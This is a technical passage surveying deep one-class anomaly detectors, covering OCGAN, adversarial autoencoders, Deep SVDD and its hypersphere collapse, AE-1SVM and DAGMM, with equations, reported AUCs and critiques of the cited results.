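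The search can also fail even when the generator works well. It starts from one random vector and may end at a poor match, which gives a normal item a high score. More starting points would help but multiply the computation. In the smart-meter detector, the generator can output only values between −1 and 1, whereas the readings for each building have a standard deviation of 1. Unless Orvati Nia and colleagues rescaled the readings in a step they do not describe, an ordinary peak two standard deviations above the mean leaves an error of at least 1 for that hour, however long the search runs. They do report occasional false alarms on rare but legitimate behaviour.

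Unstable training can change the anomaly scores from one checkpoint to the next, and the training loss may not show which checkpoint detects anomalies best. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator converges to the normal data if both networks have enough capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step. Real training meets neither condition exactly, and *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the classical convergence guarantees do not hold for neural networks. Wijayasiri and colleagues used labelled malware to choose among a hundred checkpoints, but a user with only normal data cannot do this.

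Researchers have tried to make GAN training more reliable. *GANetic Loss for Generative Adversarial Networks with a Focus on Medical Applications* (2024) reports better results from f-AnoGAN on two medical datasets after changing only the loss of the generator and discriminator. *GAN Ensemble for Anomaly Detection* (2020) trains several generators and discriminators in random pairs and averages the scores of all the pairs, so that one bad network affects the result less. In *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid adversarial training, which they blame for the instability of AnoGAN and GANomaly, and train a single network on a fixed target instead.

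## Adversarially trained codes with a one-class boundary

A detector that checks both an item's code and its reconstruction error accepts only items close to what the decoder produces from an accepted code. This helps only if accepted codes decode to normal items. Ordinary training doesn't ensure that, because it adjusts the decoder only at the codes of training items, and a boundary around those codes usually encloses gaps between them. Adversarial training is meant to fill these gaps before the boundary is fitted. It pushes the codes of normal items towards a simple distribution, such as a uniform one in a cube or a standard Gaussian, so that they occupy a region of known shape.

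An autoencoder trained this way is called an adversarial autoencoder. Its discriminator receives codes instead of images and learns to distinguish them from random vectors drawn from the target distribution. The encoder takes the generator's role and learns to produce codes that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the random vectors.

### A cube in which every code is an 8

In *OCGAN*, Perera, Nallapati and Xiang (2019) found that an autoencoder trained on handwritten 8s also reconstructed 1s, 5s, 6s and 9s well. Some codes on a path between the codes of two 8s decoded to shapes like a 1. The encoder can map a real 1 to such a code, and the decoder then reproduces it almost unchanged. They therefore train the model to decode every possible code to an 8, so that a 1 is also reconstructed as an 8 and has a large error.

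Let $E$ be the encoder and $G$ the decoder, which doubles as a generator. The encoder ends in a tanh function, which keeps each number in the code between −1 and 1, so all codes lie in a cube. The autoencoder receives an image $x$ with added noise $n$ and learns to restore the clean image. A latent discriminator $D_l$ compares its codes with vectors $s$ drawn uniformly from the cube:

$$\min_E\max_{D_l}\ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log D_l(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1-D_l(E(x+n))\big)\big]$$

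A visual discriminator $D_v$ compares real images with images decoded from random codes:

$$\min_G\max_{D_v}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log D_v(x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_s\big[\log\big(1-D_v(G(s))\big)\big]$$

The autoencoder minimises both adversarial losses plus ten times the squared reconstruction error.

Random sampling cannot cover a cube with many dimensions, and a network trained on 9s still decoded a few random codes to shapes like a 0. Perera and colleagues therefore added a search for such codes. A separate classifier learns to tell reconstructions of real images from images decoded from random codes. Before each update of the autoencoder, the search starts from random codes and takes five gradient steps towards codes whose images the classifier scores as unlike reconstructions of real images. The decoder then trains on these codes until they too produce convincing digits. The discriminators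 continue to train on ordinary random codes, because the worse images would hinder their training.

The anomaly score is the reconstruction error alone. If training worked perfectly, a one-class classifier on the codes would add nothing, because all codes in the cube would be equally likely and tanh would keep the codes of anomalies inside it too. Detection therefore depends entirely on whether the decoder produces only normal images.

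### What each part of OCGAN adds

OCGAN reached a mean AUC of 0.975 on MNIST with one digit at a time as normal data, compared with 0.970 for a variational autoencoder and 0.951 for an OC-SVM. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, its mean AUC was 0.657, with 0.531 for cars and 0.554 for trucks. Deep SVDD, a jointly trained detector, had a mean of 0.648. OCGAN's small lead could come from preprocessing, because Perera and colleagues added a step to Deep SVDD's procedure, subtracting the normal class's average image from every photograph. In tests where half the images were anomalies, OCGAN's AUC was 0.924 on clothing and 0.995 on objects photographed from many angles.

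On MNIST, the autoencoder without any discriminator had an AUC of 0.957. Adding only the latent discriminator, which spreads the codes evenly, raised this just to 0.959. Most of the gain came from then adding the visual discriminator, which forces the decoded images to look normal and raised the AUC to 0.971. The search for bad codes raised it to 0.975.

OCGAN's adversarial parts together added 0.018. The gap between two plain autoencoders in the same paper was much larger, because one of them, a denoising autoencoder used as a baseline, scored only 0.877. Much of OCGAN's lead over older autoencoders therefore came from a better basic network or better training settings.

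### A Gaussian target for codes and errors together

Perera and Patel (2021), in *A Joint Representation Learning and Feature Modeling Approach for One-class Recognition*, put a one-class classifier back on the codes. They fitted an SVDD to the two-number codes of 1s and found large empty areas inside the boundary. Many other digits also had codes inside it, but these digits generally had larger reconstruction errors than the 1s. The researchers therefore joined the code $z$, which has $k$ numbers, to $k$ copies of the reconstruction error $e$:

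$$z' = (z_1,\dots,z_k,\ e,\dots,e), \qquad e = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

The $k$ copies of the error are meant to give it as much influence as the code. They multiply the error term by $k$ in the squared distance between two such vectors, which is $\|z_a-z_b\|^2 + k(e_a-e_b)^2$.

A sphere fits tightly around data that have one peak, spread equally in all directions and have no long tails. Perera and Patel chose a standard Gaussian, which meets these conditions and is easy to sample. Training has two steps:

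1. Train the encoder, decoder and discriminator together. The autoencoder minimises $\lambda\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + L_{\text{adv}}$ with $\lambda=1$, and the discriminator maximises
$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim N(0,I)}\big[\log D(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\log\big(1-D(z')\big)\big],$$
where $s$ has $2k$ numbers.
2. Freeze the networks, compute $z'$ for every training item and fit an SVDD to these vectors.

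To score a new image, the detector encodes and decodes it, computes the error, builds $z'$ and passes it to the SVDD, so the decoder is still needed after training. Despite the paper's title, this is a two-stage detector, because the SVDD's objective never influences the features.

The combined vector can never match the target distribution, because its second half consists of identical, non-negative numbers, whereas independent Gaussian numbers differ from one another and are negative half the time. A good discriminator could always tell the real vectors from the Gaussian ones by this alone. Perera and Patel set the discriminator's learning rate to a hundredth of the autoencoder's, which may have kept it from separating the two too easily. The SVDD only needs vectors that fit better inside a sphere, not an exact match.

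### Results with the combined vector

Perera and Patel trained ten times on each class and compared mean AUCs with published results for other detectors.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| OC-SVM on principal components | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| SVDD on ordinary autoencoder codes | 0.902 | 0.636 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |
| OCGAN | 0.975 | 0.657 |
| SVDD on codes and errors with Gaussian target | 0.971 | 0.707 |

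The new detector clearly leads on photographs but not on digits, although the paper claims the best average on digits too. The OC-SVM's MNIST score is 0.913 in this paper and 0.951 in the OCGAN paper, so a gap of 0.004 between methods from different papers means little. With ordinary autoencoder codes, the SVDD did no better than an OC-SVM on principal components. Adversarial training helped most where those codes had worked worst, raising the AUC for the digit 5 from 0.758 to 0.963.

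A third test used 780 images of stop signs for training and 20 deliberately altered signs as anomalies. In the results table, the new method has an AUC of 0.852, compared with 0.803 for Deep SVDD. But the text gives 0.940 for an SVDD on ordinary codes and describes the new method as 2.6% better, which contradicts the table.

The ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effects of the Gaussian target and the added error.

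| Training | Reconstruction error | SVDD on codes | SVDD on codes and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.626 | 0.636 | not tested |
| With Gaussian target | 0.634 | 0.686 | 0.706 |

The Gaussian target improved the SVDD by 0.050 but the reconstruction error by only 0.008. This agrees with OCGAN's ablation, where the latent discriminator hardly helped an error-based score. Shaping the codes seems to help mainly when a classifier uses them. The untested combination would have shown how much adding the reconstruction error helps without adversarial training. The plots suggest that the SVDD drew a plain sphere around the codes. A Gaussian kernel can follow an irregular cloud of codes, so it might have achieved part of the gain without reshaping them.

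Beggel, Pfeiffer and Bischl (2019) had already combined the two signals more simply in *Robust Anomaly Detection in Images using Adversarial Autoencoders*. They trained on T-shirts, with a two-number code and a Gaussian target, and used pullovers as anomalies. The reconstruction error gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of anomalies caught and the share of normal items accepted) of 0.72, and the Gaussian density of the code gave 0.73. Flagging an image if either score indicated an anomaly gave 0.80. An OC-SVM fitted to the two scores did no better.

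Another OC-SVM on the codes cleaned contaminated training data by repeatedly removing the least normal 2% of the training items. The network was later retrained to reconstruct some of the removed items badly. When 1% of the training images were pullovers, balanced accuracy on T-shirts and pullovers was 0.74 for an ordinary autoencoder, 0.70 with the Gaussian target and 0.81 after cleaning. For 0s contaminated with 2s, the figures were 0.69, 0.91 and 0.94. The ordinary autoencoder also had a different code size (32 numbers), so the first two figures in each set don't isolate the effect of the Gaussian target.

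### Separate groups and empty centres

Forcing codes to match a simple distribution can close a gap between normal codes, which places anomalies from that gap inside the normal region. Suppose normal items are numbers spread evenly over two intervals, from 0 to 1 and from 9 to 10, and the target is uniform between −1 and 1. An encoder that preserves order must map the lower interval to codes from −1 to 0 and the upper one to codes from 0 to 1. Everything between 1 and 9 gets the code 0, in the middle of the normal region. An encoder that copied its input would have left an anomaly at 5 four units from the nearest normal code.

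The reconstruction error may still catch this anomaly if the decoder turns the code 0 into 1 or 9. But neural decoders are continuous, so as the code moves from one group to the other, the output must pass through every value in between, including 5. In any number of dimensions, a continuous function cannot split a connected region, such as a cube or a ball, into separate pieces, so if normal data form separate groups, no decoder can cover them all and still produce only normal items. Training can at best make the transition so abrupt that few codes fall in it. Tests with one digit as normal data largely avoid this problem, and Beggel and colleagues recommend a single Gaussian only where normal items resemble one another, as in quality control.

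Another difficulty is that, in high dimensions, the sphere around the normal codes is almost empty inside. A standard Gaussian vector of 128 numbers has an average length of about 11.3, with a standard deviation of only 0.7, so nearly all normal codes lie in a thin shell. A plain SVDD would give its best score to a code at the centre, even though that code is about 16 standard deviations shorter than a typical normal code. OCGAN's cube has the same weakness, because random codes almost never fall near its centre and the visual discriminator rarely receives images decoded from there.

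Xiao, Sun and Fan (2023), in *Restricted Generative Projection for One-Class Classification and Anomaly Detection*, tried a target that avoids the empty centre. They spread the codes evenly over the surface of a sphere of radius $r$ and used $\big|\|z\|-r\big|$ as one possible score, so codes that are too short count as anomalous too. Instead of a discriminator, they minimised the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares codes $z$ with target samples $t$ through a kernel:

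$$\overline{k(z,z')} + \overline{k(t,t')} - 2\,\overline{k(z,t)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs. The result is small when codes resemble target samples as much as they resemble each other. Xiao and colleagues kept the reconstruction error in the objective because an encoder trained only to match the target samples could map any data to them and lose the difference between normal and abnormal items.

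On clothing images, using the surface of the sphere as the target distribution gave a mean AUC of 0.947, while a truncated Gaussian, a filled ball and a thick shell gave 0.931 to 0.938. On CIFAR-10, all four targets gave between 0.713 and 0.722. Having a target may matter more than its exact shape. However, the codes never matched the targets exactly, and the average distance to the nearest training codes usually worked better than the score based on the sphere. This weakens the case for a fixed boundary, since the target distribution was chosen to make such a boundary sufficient.

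*One-Class Classification for Wafer Map using Adversarial Autoencoder with DSVDD Prior* (2021) instead based the target's shape on Deep SVDD's sphere. On semiconductor wafer maps, this gave a higher F1 but lower recall than a Gaussian target.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

OCGAN is now mainly a baseline, and recent papers tend to copy its published results instead of rerunning it. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation*, list it at 0.656 on CIFAR-10, with the same figures for each class as the original paper. Their detector, PLUME, learns to separate the features of normal images from slightly altered copies of them, and reached 0.845.

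Most of this lead probably comes from the features. PLUME takes them from a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whereas OCGAN learned only from the normal class. Even a simpler version that added Gaussian noise to the frozen features reached 0.775. The 0.845 is somewhat optimistic because Hermary and colleagues chose the best training checkpoint by its test AUC and the best setting for each class. With one setting for all classes, PLUME still reached 0.834. The 2021 detector's 0.707 is also well below these figures.

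More recently, Wijayasiri, Fok and Thing (2026), in *SAGEGAN*, matched the mean and variance of their malware detector's codes to those of a learned Gaussian. They reported an AUC of 0.898, compared with 0.847 for GANomaly and 0.794 for f-AnoGAN on the same files. As in OCGAN, the score does not use the codes.

A closer match to the target doesn't guarantee better detection. In Wijayasiri and colleagues' later comparison of latent priors, codes trained with a photon-count prior matched their target more closely and spread over more dimensions than codes trained with the Gaussian prior of the same size, but detection accuracy was similar.

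*Towards Modality-Agnostic Medical Image Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies the idea after feature learning. According to the paper, distance scores become unreliable when normal features don't form a compact cluster, so its method refines how the features are arranged before fitting a Gaussian to them.

The Gaussian target has also returned in self-supervised learning, which trains general features without labels. *LeJEPA* (2025) replaces the discriminator with a statistical test. It projects the features onto many directions, checks along each whether the values look like a standard Gaussian, and averages the results. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) argues that the resulting features do not spread equally in all directions and should not. Its formulas imply that features can come close to passing such a test while leaving most of the target region empty. For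 example, if 512-dimensional Gaussian features vary equally in 64 directions and not at all in the others, their variance along a random direction typically differs from the target by only about a sixth.

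## Training features and boundary together: Deep SVDD and AE-1SVM

Two-stage detectors are criticized because the features that best reconstruct an item are not always the ones that distinguish anomalies. Suppose a machine has two sensors whose normal readings have standard deviations of 10 and 0.1, and a linear autoencoder must compress each pair of readings into a one-number code. It will store the first reading, because that removes nearly all the reconstruction error. If a fault shifts the second reading by 1, ten times its standard deviation, the code stays the same, and a classifier that receives only the code cannot detect the fault.

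Jointly trained detectors include the one-class objective in the network's loss. This can recover such faults, but it also lets the network reach a perfect loss by producing the same output for every input.

### Deep SVDD

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, turned SVDD's sphere into a training objective for a neural network. Their method, Deep SVDD, needs no kernel because the network itself provides the mapping. It has three steps:

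1. Train an autoencoder on normal items and discard its decoder.
2. Run the training items through the encoder $E$ once and fix the centre $c$ at the mean of their codes.
3. Train the encoder further to bring the codes closer to $c$, by minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|E(x_i)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

The second term, called weight decay, penalizes large weights $W^\ell$ in each layer $\ell$. Ruff and colleagues set its factor to $\lambda=10^{-6}$. The anomaly score is the squared distance $\|E(x)-c\|^2$. Computing it takes one pass through the encoder and doesn't require storing any training items.

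A soft-boundary variant also learns a radius $R$ and penalises only the codes outside it:

$$R^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \|E(x_i)-c\|^2-R^2\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_\ell\|W^\ell\|_F^2$$

As in the OC-SVM, $\nu$ limits the share of training items outside the boundary. Ruff and colleagues held the radius $R$ fixed for five epochs (passes through the training data) at a time, then solved for its best value given the current codes. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) argues that the centre and radius are still heuristic estimates, so the sphere can differ markedly from the true one.

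Deep SVDD's loss favours features that hardly vary among normal items. For a single linear unit with weights of fixed length and the centre at the mean, the loss is the variance of the normal data along one direction. Training would pick the direction with the least variance, whereas a linear autoencoder picks the one with the most. In the sensor example, such a unit would keep the second reading and detect the fault, but miss a fault that shifted the first reading by 100. Joint training therefore changes which anomalies the model can detect, and does not always improve detection.

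Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD by treating one class at a time as normal. Its mean AUC was 0.948 on MNIST and 0.648 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.897 and 0.594 for the reconstruction error of an autoencoder with the same encoder architecture. The soft-boundary variant did slightly worse than this simpler one, with 0.935 and 0.633, perhaps because the training data contained no anomalies for it to leave outside the boundary. The experiment doesn't test the complaint against two-stage detectors, because Ruff and colleagues fitted their OC-SVM to principal components rather than to the frozen autoencoder's codes.

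### Why the sphere can collapse

If the encoder maps every input to $c$, the distance term of the loss reaches its minimum of zero, leaving only weight decay. But every item, normal or anomalous, then has the same score, so the AUC is 0.5. This failure is called hypersphere collapse, and Ruff and colleagues proved that several ordinary design choices make it possible.

One problem is a centre that training can move. If all the weights of a network without bias terms are zero, it outputs zero for every input, so a centre at zero gives zero loss. Training can easily drift towards this solution, because halving both the centre and the weights of a linear last layer cuts every squared distance to a quarter. A fixed centre must not be at zero either, because setting all the weights to zero would again give zero loss.

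Bias terms allow collapse even with a fixed, non-zero centre $c$. A layer with a bias computes $\sigma(Wz+b)$, where $z$ is the previous layer's output and $\sigma$ is the activation function. If $W=0$, the layer outputs $\sigma(b)$ for every input, and the later layers can map this constant to $c$.

Activation functions with an upper limit can act as a bias. A sigmoid unit outputs $1/(1+e^{-wz})$, which is always below 1. If its input $z$ always lies between 0.2 and 1, a weight of $w=50$ gives outputs between 0.99995 and 1, and this near-constant value can act as a bias in the next layer. A ReLU has no upper limit, and an output at its lower limit of zero contributes nothing to the next layer.

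Ruff and colleagues therefore removed all bias terms, fixed a non-zero centre and used leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by 0.1. These rules still don't exclude every constant mapping, because a pixel with the same non-zero value in every image can also serve as a bias.

### A falling loss and a falling AUC

The detector can get worse well before a complete collapse. Suppose each item has three inputs: a constant 1 and two measurements, $u$ and $v$. There are four normal items, one for each combination of $u=\pm2$ and $v=\pm1$. A linear encoder without biases produces the code $(1+au,\ bv)$, where the 1 comes from the constant input. With starting weights $a=b=1$, the mean code is $(1,0)$, which becomes the centre. The score and the loss, ignoring weight decay, are then

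$$\|E(x)-c\|^2=a^2u^2+b^2v^2, \qquad \text{loss}=4a^2+b^2.$$

Gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 multiplies $a$ by 0.92 and $b$ by 0.98 at each step. The table shows two anomalies over the course of training, one with $u=4$ and $v=0$ and the other with $u=0$ and $v=3$. All four normal items have the same score, which equals the loss.

| Steps | Loss and normal score | Score for $u=4$ | Score for $v=3$ | AUC |
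|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 16.0 | 9.00 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 3.02 | 6.01 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.324 | 0.108 | 2.68 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.018 | 0.0000009 | 0.158 | 0.5 |

The loss falls throughout, but the AUC never improves, and from the 20th step the first anomaly scores lower than every normal item. Training shrinks $a$ faster than $b$ because $u$ varies more among normal items. If both weights had shrunk at the same rate, the ranking would have stayed the same, so a small loss is not harmful in itself.

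The codes still contain enough information to detect both anomalies. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation over the normal items, as a two-stage detector would, gives scores of 4 and 9 for the anomalies and 2 for the normal items. Only an exactly constant code, or one that varies too little for the computer's precision, would lose this information.

Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, give a more extreme example. For normal data from a standard Gaussian in $d>2$ dimensions and a centre at zero, the mapping $E(x)=x/(\alpha\|x\|^2)$ has an average loss of $1/(\alpha^2(d-2))$. With $d=10$ and $\alpha=10$, this is 0.00125, compared with 10 for a mapping that leaves the data unchanged. But the code of $x$ has length $1/(\alpha\|x\|)$, so less probable items get lower scores, which exactly reverses the ranking. The example proves that the loss allows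 this reversal, but because they built the mapping by hand, it doesn't show that training would produce one.

### Remedies and their costs

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) calls protection against collapse a recurring question in the field. Restricting the architecture is the simplest protection, but Chong, Ruff and colleagues (2020) argue in *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* that a network without biases may learn worse features.

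Their results suggest that biases matter less than how fast the network trains. Starting from a pretrained image network, they got a mean AUC of 0.679 on CIFAR-10 without biases and 0.677 with them. When they raised the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent, to ten or a hundred times its usual value, standard Deep SVDD collapsed even without biases.

Chong and colleagues tried two additions to the loss. One penalises codes that vary too little within a batch of training items:

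$$\max\big(0,\ t-\text{average variance of the code's coordinates}\big)$$

A fixed threshold $t$ prevented collapse at high learning rates but could severely hinder feature learning. They therefore started at $t=0.1$ and divided it by ten every three epochs. By the end of a 30-epoch run, $t$ is $10^{-10}$, which leaves almost no protection, and this version still collapsed at high learning rates.

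The other addition is noise from an extra layer trained to predict random yes-or-no labels from the code. The labels change at every step, so the layer's gradients keep disturbing the encoder. However, the best prediction for random labels is always a probability of one half, and a constant code allows this as well as any other. The noise can disturb training as it heads toward collapse, but it doesn't make the collapsed solution any worse, which may explain why this version also collapsed at high learning rates.

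At the usual rate, noise raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.913 for photographs with random strokes drawn on them. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.071 and 0.036, so the gain is uncertain. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, the AUC was 0.686, hardly above the standard version's. Chong and colleagues also used validation data that included anomalies to choose the best epoch and the number of random labels.

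Another remedy is to keep the decoder and add its reconstruction error to the loss. Abu Zaid and colleagues list DASVDD and DSPSVDD among the methods that do this. The decoder cannot rebuild different items from identical codes, so complete collapse would increase the loss. But the decoder can still magnify codes that have shrunk, so the added term does little to prevent the uneven shrinking in the example above. The user must also choose the weight of the reconstruction error, and a large weight brings back the features that joint training was supposed to improve on.

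Abu Zaid and colleagues themselves use a normalizing flow, a network that is invertible and so cannot map two items to the same code. Theirs stretches or shrinks volume by the same factor everywhere. Fitting it to the data by maximum likelihood amounts to minimising

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|E(x_i)-c\|^2-\ln|\det J|,$$

where $|\det J|$ is the volume factor. For example, if the flow multiplies standard Gaussian data in $d$ dimensions by $s$, the loss is $ds^2-d\ln s$. It goes to infinity as $s$ approaches zero and is lowest at $s^2=1/2$, so shrinking everything to a point is the worst solution instead of the best. A constant volume factor also ensures that less probable items under the fitted model always lie farther from the centre.

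The drawback of an invertible network is that its code must have as many numbers as its input. Abu Zaid and colleagues therefore also tried placing the flow after a variational autoencoder's encoder. In their main tests, they replaced the ordinary flows in existing image detectors with their own. On factory images, this raised one detector's mean AUC from 0.725 to 0.908 and cut the standard deviation between runs from 0.128 to 0.011, but another detector's AUC hardly changed (0.913 to 0.910). These tests compare two kinds of flow, so they don't show how much better the method is than Deep SVDD at detecting anomalies in images.

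### AE-1SVM and random Fourier features

In *Scalable and Interpretable One-class SVMs with Deep Learning and Random Fourier Features*, Nguyen and Ngo (2018) trained an autoencoder and an OC-SVM together as a model called AE-1SVM. A standard OC-SVM with a Gaussian kernel compares every pair of training items, which is slow on large datasets and hard to combine with a network that trains on small batches. AE-1SVM instead approximates the kernel with features computed separately for each item.

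The approximation draws $D$ random directions $\omega_j$ from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $2\gamma$ in each coordinate. It then turns a code $z$ into $2D$ numbers, called random Fourier features:

$$h(z)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\big(\cos\omega_1^\top z,\dots,\cos\omega_D^\top z,\ \sin\omega_1^\top z,\dots,\sin\omega_D^\top z\big)$$

Because $\cos a\cos b+\sin a\sin b=\cos(a-b)$, the dot product of two such vectors is

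$$\langle h(z),h(z')\rangle=\frac{1}{D}\sum_j\cos\big(\omega_j^\top(z-z')\big).$$

The expected value of each cosine is the Gaussian kernel, $e^{-\gamma\|z-z'\|^2}$. The standard deviation of the average is at most $1/\sqrt{2D}$, or 0.032 for 500 directions. A linear OC-SVM on $h(z)$ therefore approximates one with a Gaussian kernel. Since sines and cosines have simple derivatives, gradient descent can adjust the encoder, the decoder and the boundary together. The same derivatives show which input features contribute most to an item's score.

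For a batch of $n$ items, the joint loss is

$$\alpha\,L(x,\hat{x})+\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2-\rho+\frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i\max\big(0,\ \rho-\langle w,h(z_i)\rangle\big),$$

where $L$ is the reconstruction loss, $\alpha$ its weight, and the rest is the OC-SVM's objective with the slack written out.

Collapse also minimizes the OC-SVM part. Each $h(z)$ has length 1, so if all codes are identical, setting $w=h(z)$ and $\rho=1$ brings this part to −1/2, its lowest possible value. Only the reconstruction loss prevents collapse. Nguyen and Ngo set $\alpha$ to 1,000 or 10,000, depending on the dataset. With the best-fitting boundary, the OC-SVM part lies between −1/2 and 0 for any codes. At $\alpha=1{,}000$, collapse could therefore lower the total loss only if it raised the reconstruction loss by less than 0.0005.

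With such a large weight on reconstruction, joint training mainly affects which code the encoder learns among those that reconstruct the data about equally well. This can still help. For instance, the encoder can scale its codes to suit the kernel width, whereas in a two-stage detector someone has to tune $\gamma$.

Nguyen and Ngo compared AE-1SVM with two OC-SVMs, one on the raw data and another on the codes of a separately trained autoencoder of the same design. The training data contained 0.9% to 7.2% anomalies. The table gives mean AUCs over 20 runs.

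| Dataset | OC-SVM, raw data | OC-SVM, separate codes | AE-1SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForestCover | 0.930 | 0.790 | 0.949 |
| Shuttle | 0.934 | 0.850 | 0.975 |
| KDDCup99 (network traffic) | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.966 |
| USPS digits | 0.975 | 0.954 | 0.993 |
| MNIST digits | 0.830 | 0.796 | 0.812 |

AE-1SVM beats separate training on all five datasets, but the separate autoencoder was probably undertrained. Nguyen and Ngo trained it for only as many epochs as AE-1SVM, and on four datasets its codes gave worse results than the raw data. In the planet experiment, the codes helped every classifier. The results show that joint training makes better use of a limited number of epochs, but they don't establish that it beats a well-trained two-stage detector. Pinon and colleagues' later method, OCSVM-guided training, allows a closer comparison.

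On MNIST, AE-1SVM did worse than an OC-SVM on raw pixels, although the paper's text says it outperformed this baseline everywhere. A convolutional version reached 0.856, but the paper includes no separately trained convolutional autoencoder for comparison.

The gain in speed is clearer. On ForestCover, the largest dataset, AE-1SVM trained in about 20 seconds and scored the test set in 0.7 seconds, whereas the two-stage detector took 250 seconds to train and 80 seconds to score. On MNIST, AE-1SVM took slightly longer to train than the two-stage detector.

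### One-class neural networks and DAGMM

Chalapathy and colleagues dropped the kernel altogether. Their one-class neural network passes a pretrained encoder's code $z$ through a further layer with weights $V$ and activation $g$, and minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|w\|^2+\frac{1}{2}\|V\|_F^2+\frac{1}{\nu N}\sum_i\max\big(0,\ r-\langle w,g(Vz_i)\rangle\big)-r.$$

The encoder continues to train along with the new layers. Training alternates between improving the network for a fixed threshold $r$ and setting $r$ to its best value, the $\nu$-quantile of the network's outputs. With $\nu=0.1$, a tenth of the training items fall below the threshold. Unlike the OC-SVM's objective, this one is not convex, so training may stop at a solution that isn't the best.

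The one-class neural network's AUC averaged 0.924 over the ten MNIST digits and 0.612 over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, slightly below Deep SVDD's 0.929 and 0.624 in the same experiments. A robust autoencoder, which sets aside data it cannot easily rebuild, reached 0.992 and 0.682 and beat the one-class neural network on all 20 classes. The training sets contained some anomalies, which suits a robust method, but even an ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error did better on average than the one-class neural network, with 0.985 and 0.672. Chalapathy and colleagues criticized two-stage detectors but did not include one in these comparisons.

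DAGMM, which Zong, Song and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a density in place of a boundary. It joins each code to measures of its reconstruction error, an idea that Perera and Patel later used with an SVDD, and models the combined vector $z'$ as a mixture of $K$ Gaussians. A second network estimates which Gaussian each item belongs to. The joint loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2-\frac{\lambda_1}{N}\sum_i\log p(z'_i)+\lambda_2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_j\frac{1}{\sigma_{kj}^2},$$

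where $\sigma_{kj}^2$ is the variance of Gaussian $k$ along coordinate $j$. The anomaly score is $-\log p(z')$. Without the last term, the codes could gather at a single point, where the density would grow without limit. The penalty on small variances prevents this, much like Chong and colleagues' variance term.

Zong and colleagues reported F1 scores up to 14% better than those of earlier detectors. Nguyen and Ngo object that if the training data contain many similar anomalies, a Gaussian mixture may fit one of its components to them and classify them as normal.

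### Noticing the decline without labelled anomalies

De Melo Costa, Rimmel and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Convergence Collapse in Fixed-Target Anomaly Detectors via Kernel-Anchored Locality Regularization*, measured how much AUC detectors lose by training too long. They trained six detectors for 100 epochs on six tabular datasets and subtracted each detector's final AUC from its highest during training. Deep SVDD lost 0.119 on a thyroid dataset, 0.034 on another and at most 0.019 on the other four. A loss measured this way can't be negative, so random fluctuations could explain the small losses, but probably not the loss of 0.119.

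A perfect loss provably removes all differences in score wherever the training inputs lie. Detectors that add heavy noise to their inputs also train on the region where anomalies occur, so the result applies there too. Deep SVDD trains only on normal items, so its decline has been observed but not proved.

In a longer test of several detectors on one dataset, the best stopping point varied by more than a factor of 100 and depended on the random seed. For one detector related to Deep SVDD, held-out normal items had almost the same error as the training items throughout, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline.

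Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *EntropyStop*, proposed a stopping signal that needs no labels but does need some anomalies in the training data. They divide each item's loss $s_i$ by the total and compute the entropy of these shares:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i, \qquad p_i=\frac{s_i}{\sum_j s_j}$$

Normal items are numerous and similar, so the network usually learns them first. As their losses fall and those of the anomalies stay high, a few items account for more of the total loss, and $H$ drops. Training stops near the lowest $H$. Shrinking all the losses by the same factor changes neither $H$ nor the ranking, so it cannot trigger a false alarm. On 47 datasets, an autoencoder that stopped this way did better than ensembles of autoencoders and needed less than 2% of their training time.

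The signal isn't always reliable. If $H$ is computed from all six items in the worked example, it falls from 1.67 to 1.04 over the 100 steps while the AUC halves, because the anomaly in $v$ stands out more and more as the other anomaly disappears. The example's anomalies take no part in training, so it doesn't quite match the setting Huang and colleagues had in mind. With clean training data, $H$ only measures how unevenly the loss is spread among normal items.

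Averaging several runs makes the results depend less on the random seed. *Needle in a Haystack* (2026), which uses Deep SVDD to look for rare malignant cells, averages the scores of networks trained from different seeds when it has only 9,185 normal image patches, but uses a single network when it has about 640,000.

De Melo Costa and colleagues instead limit how far training can move the score. They start from a kernel-weighted average $\bar{x}$ of the training items, in which items close to $x$ count most. The distance $\|x-\bar{x}\|$ is already an anomaly score that needs no training, and it keeps growing as $x$ moves away from the data. The network may only add a correction $g(x)$ shorter than a fixed radius $r$:

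$$s(x)=\|x-\bar{x}+g(x)\|, \qquad \big|s(x)-\|x-\bar{x}\|\big|<r$$

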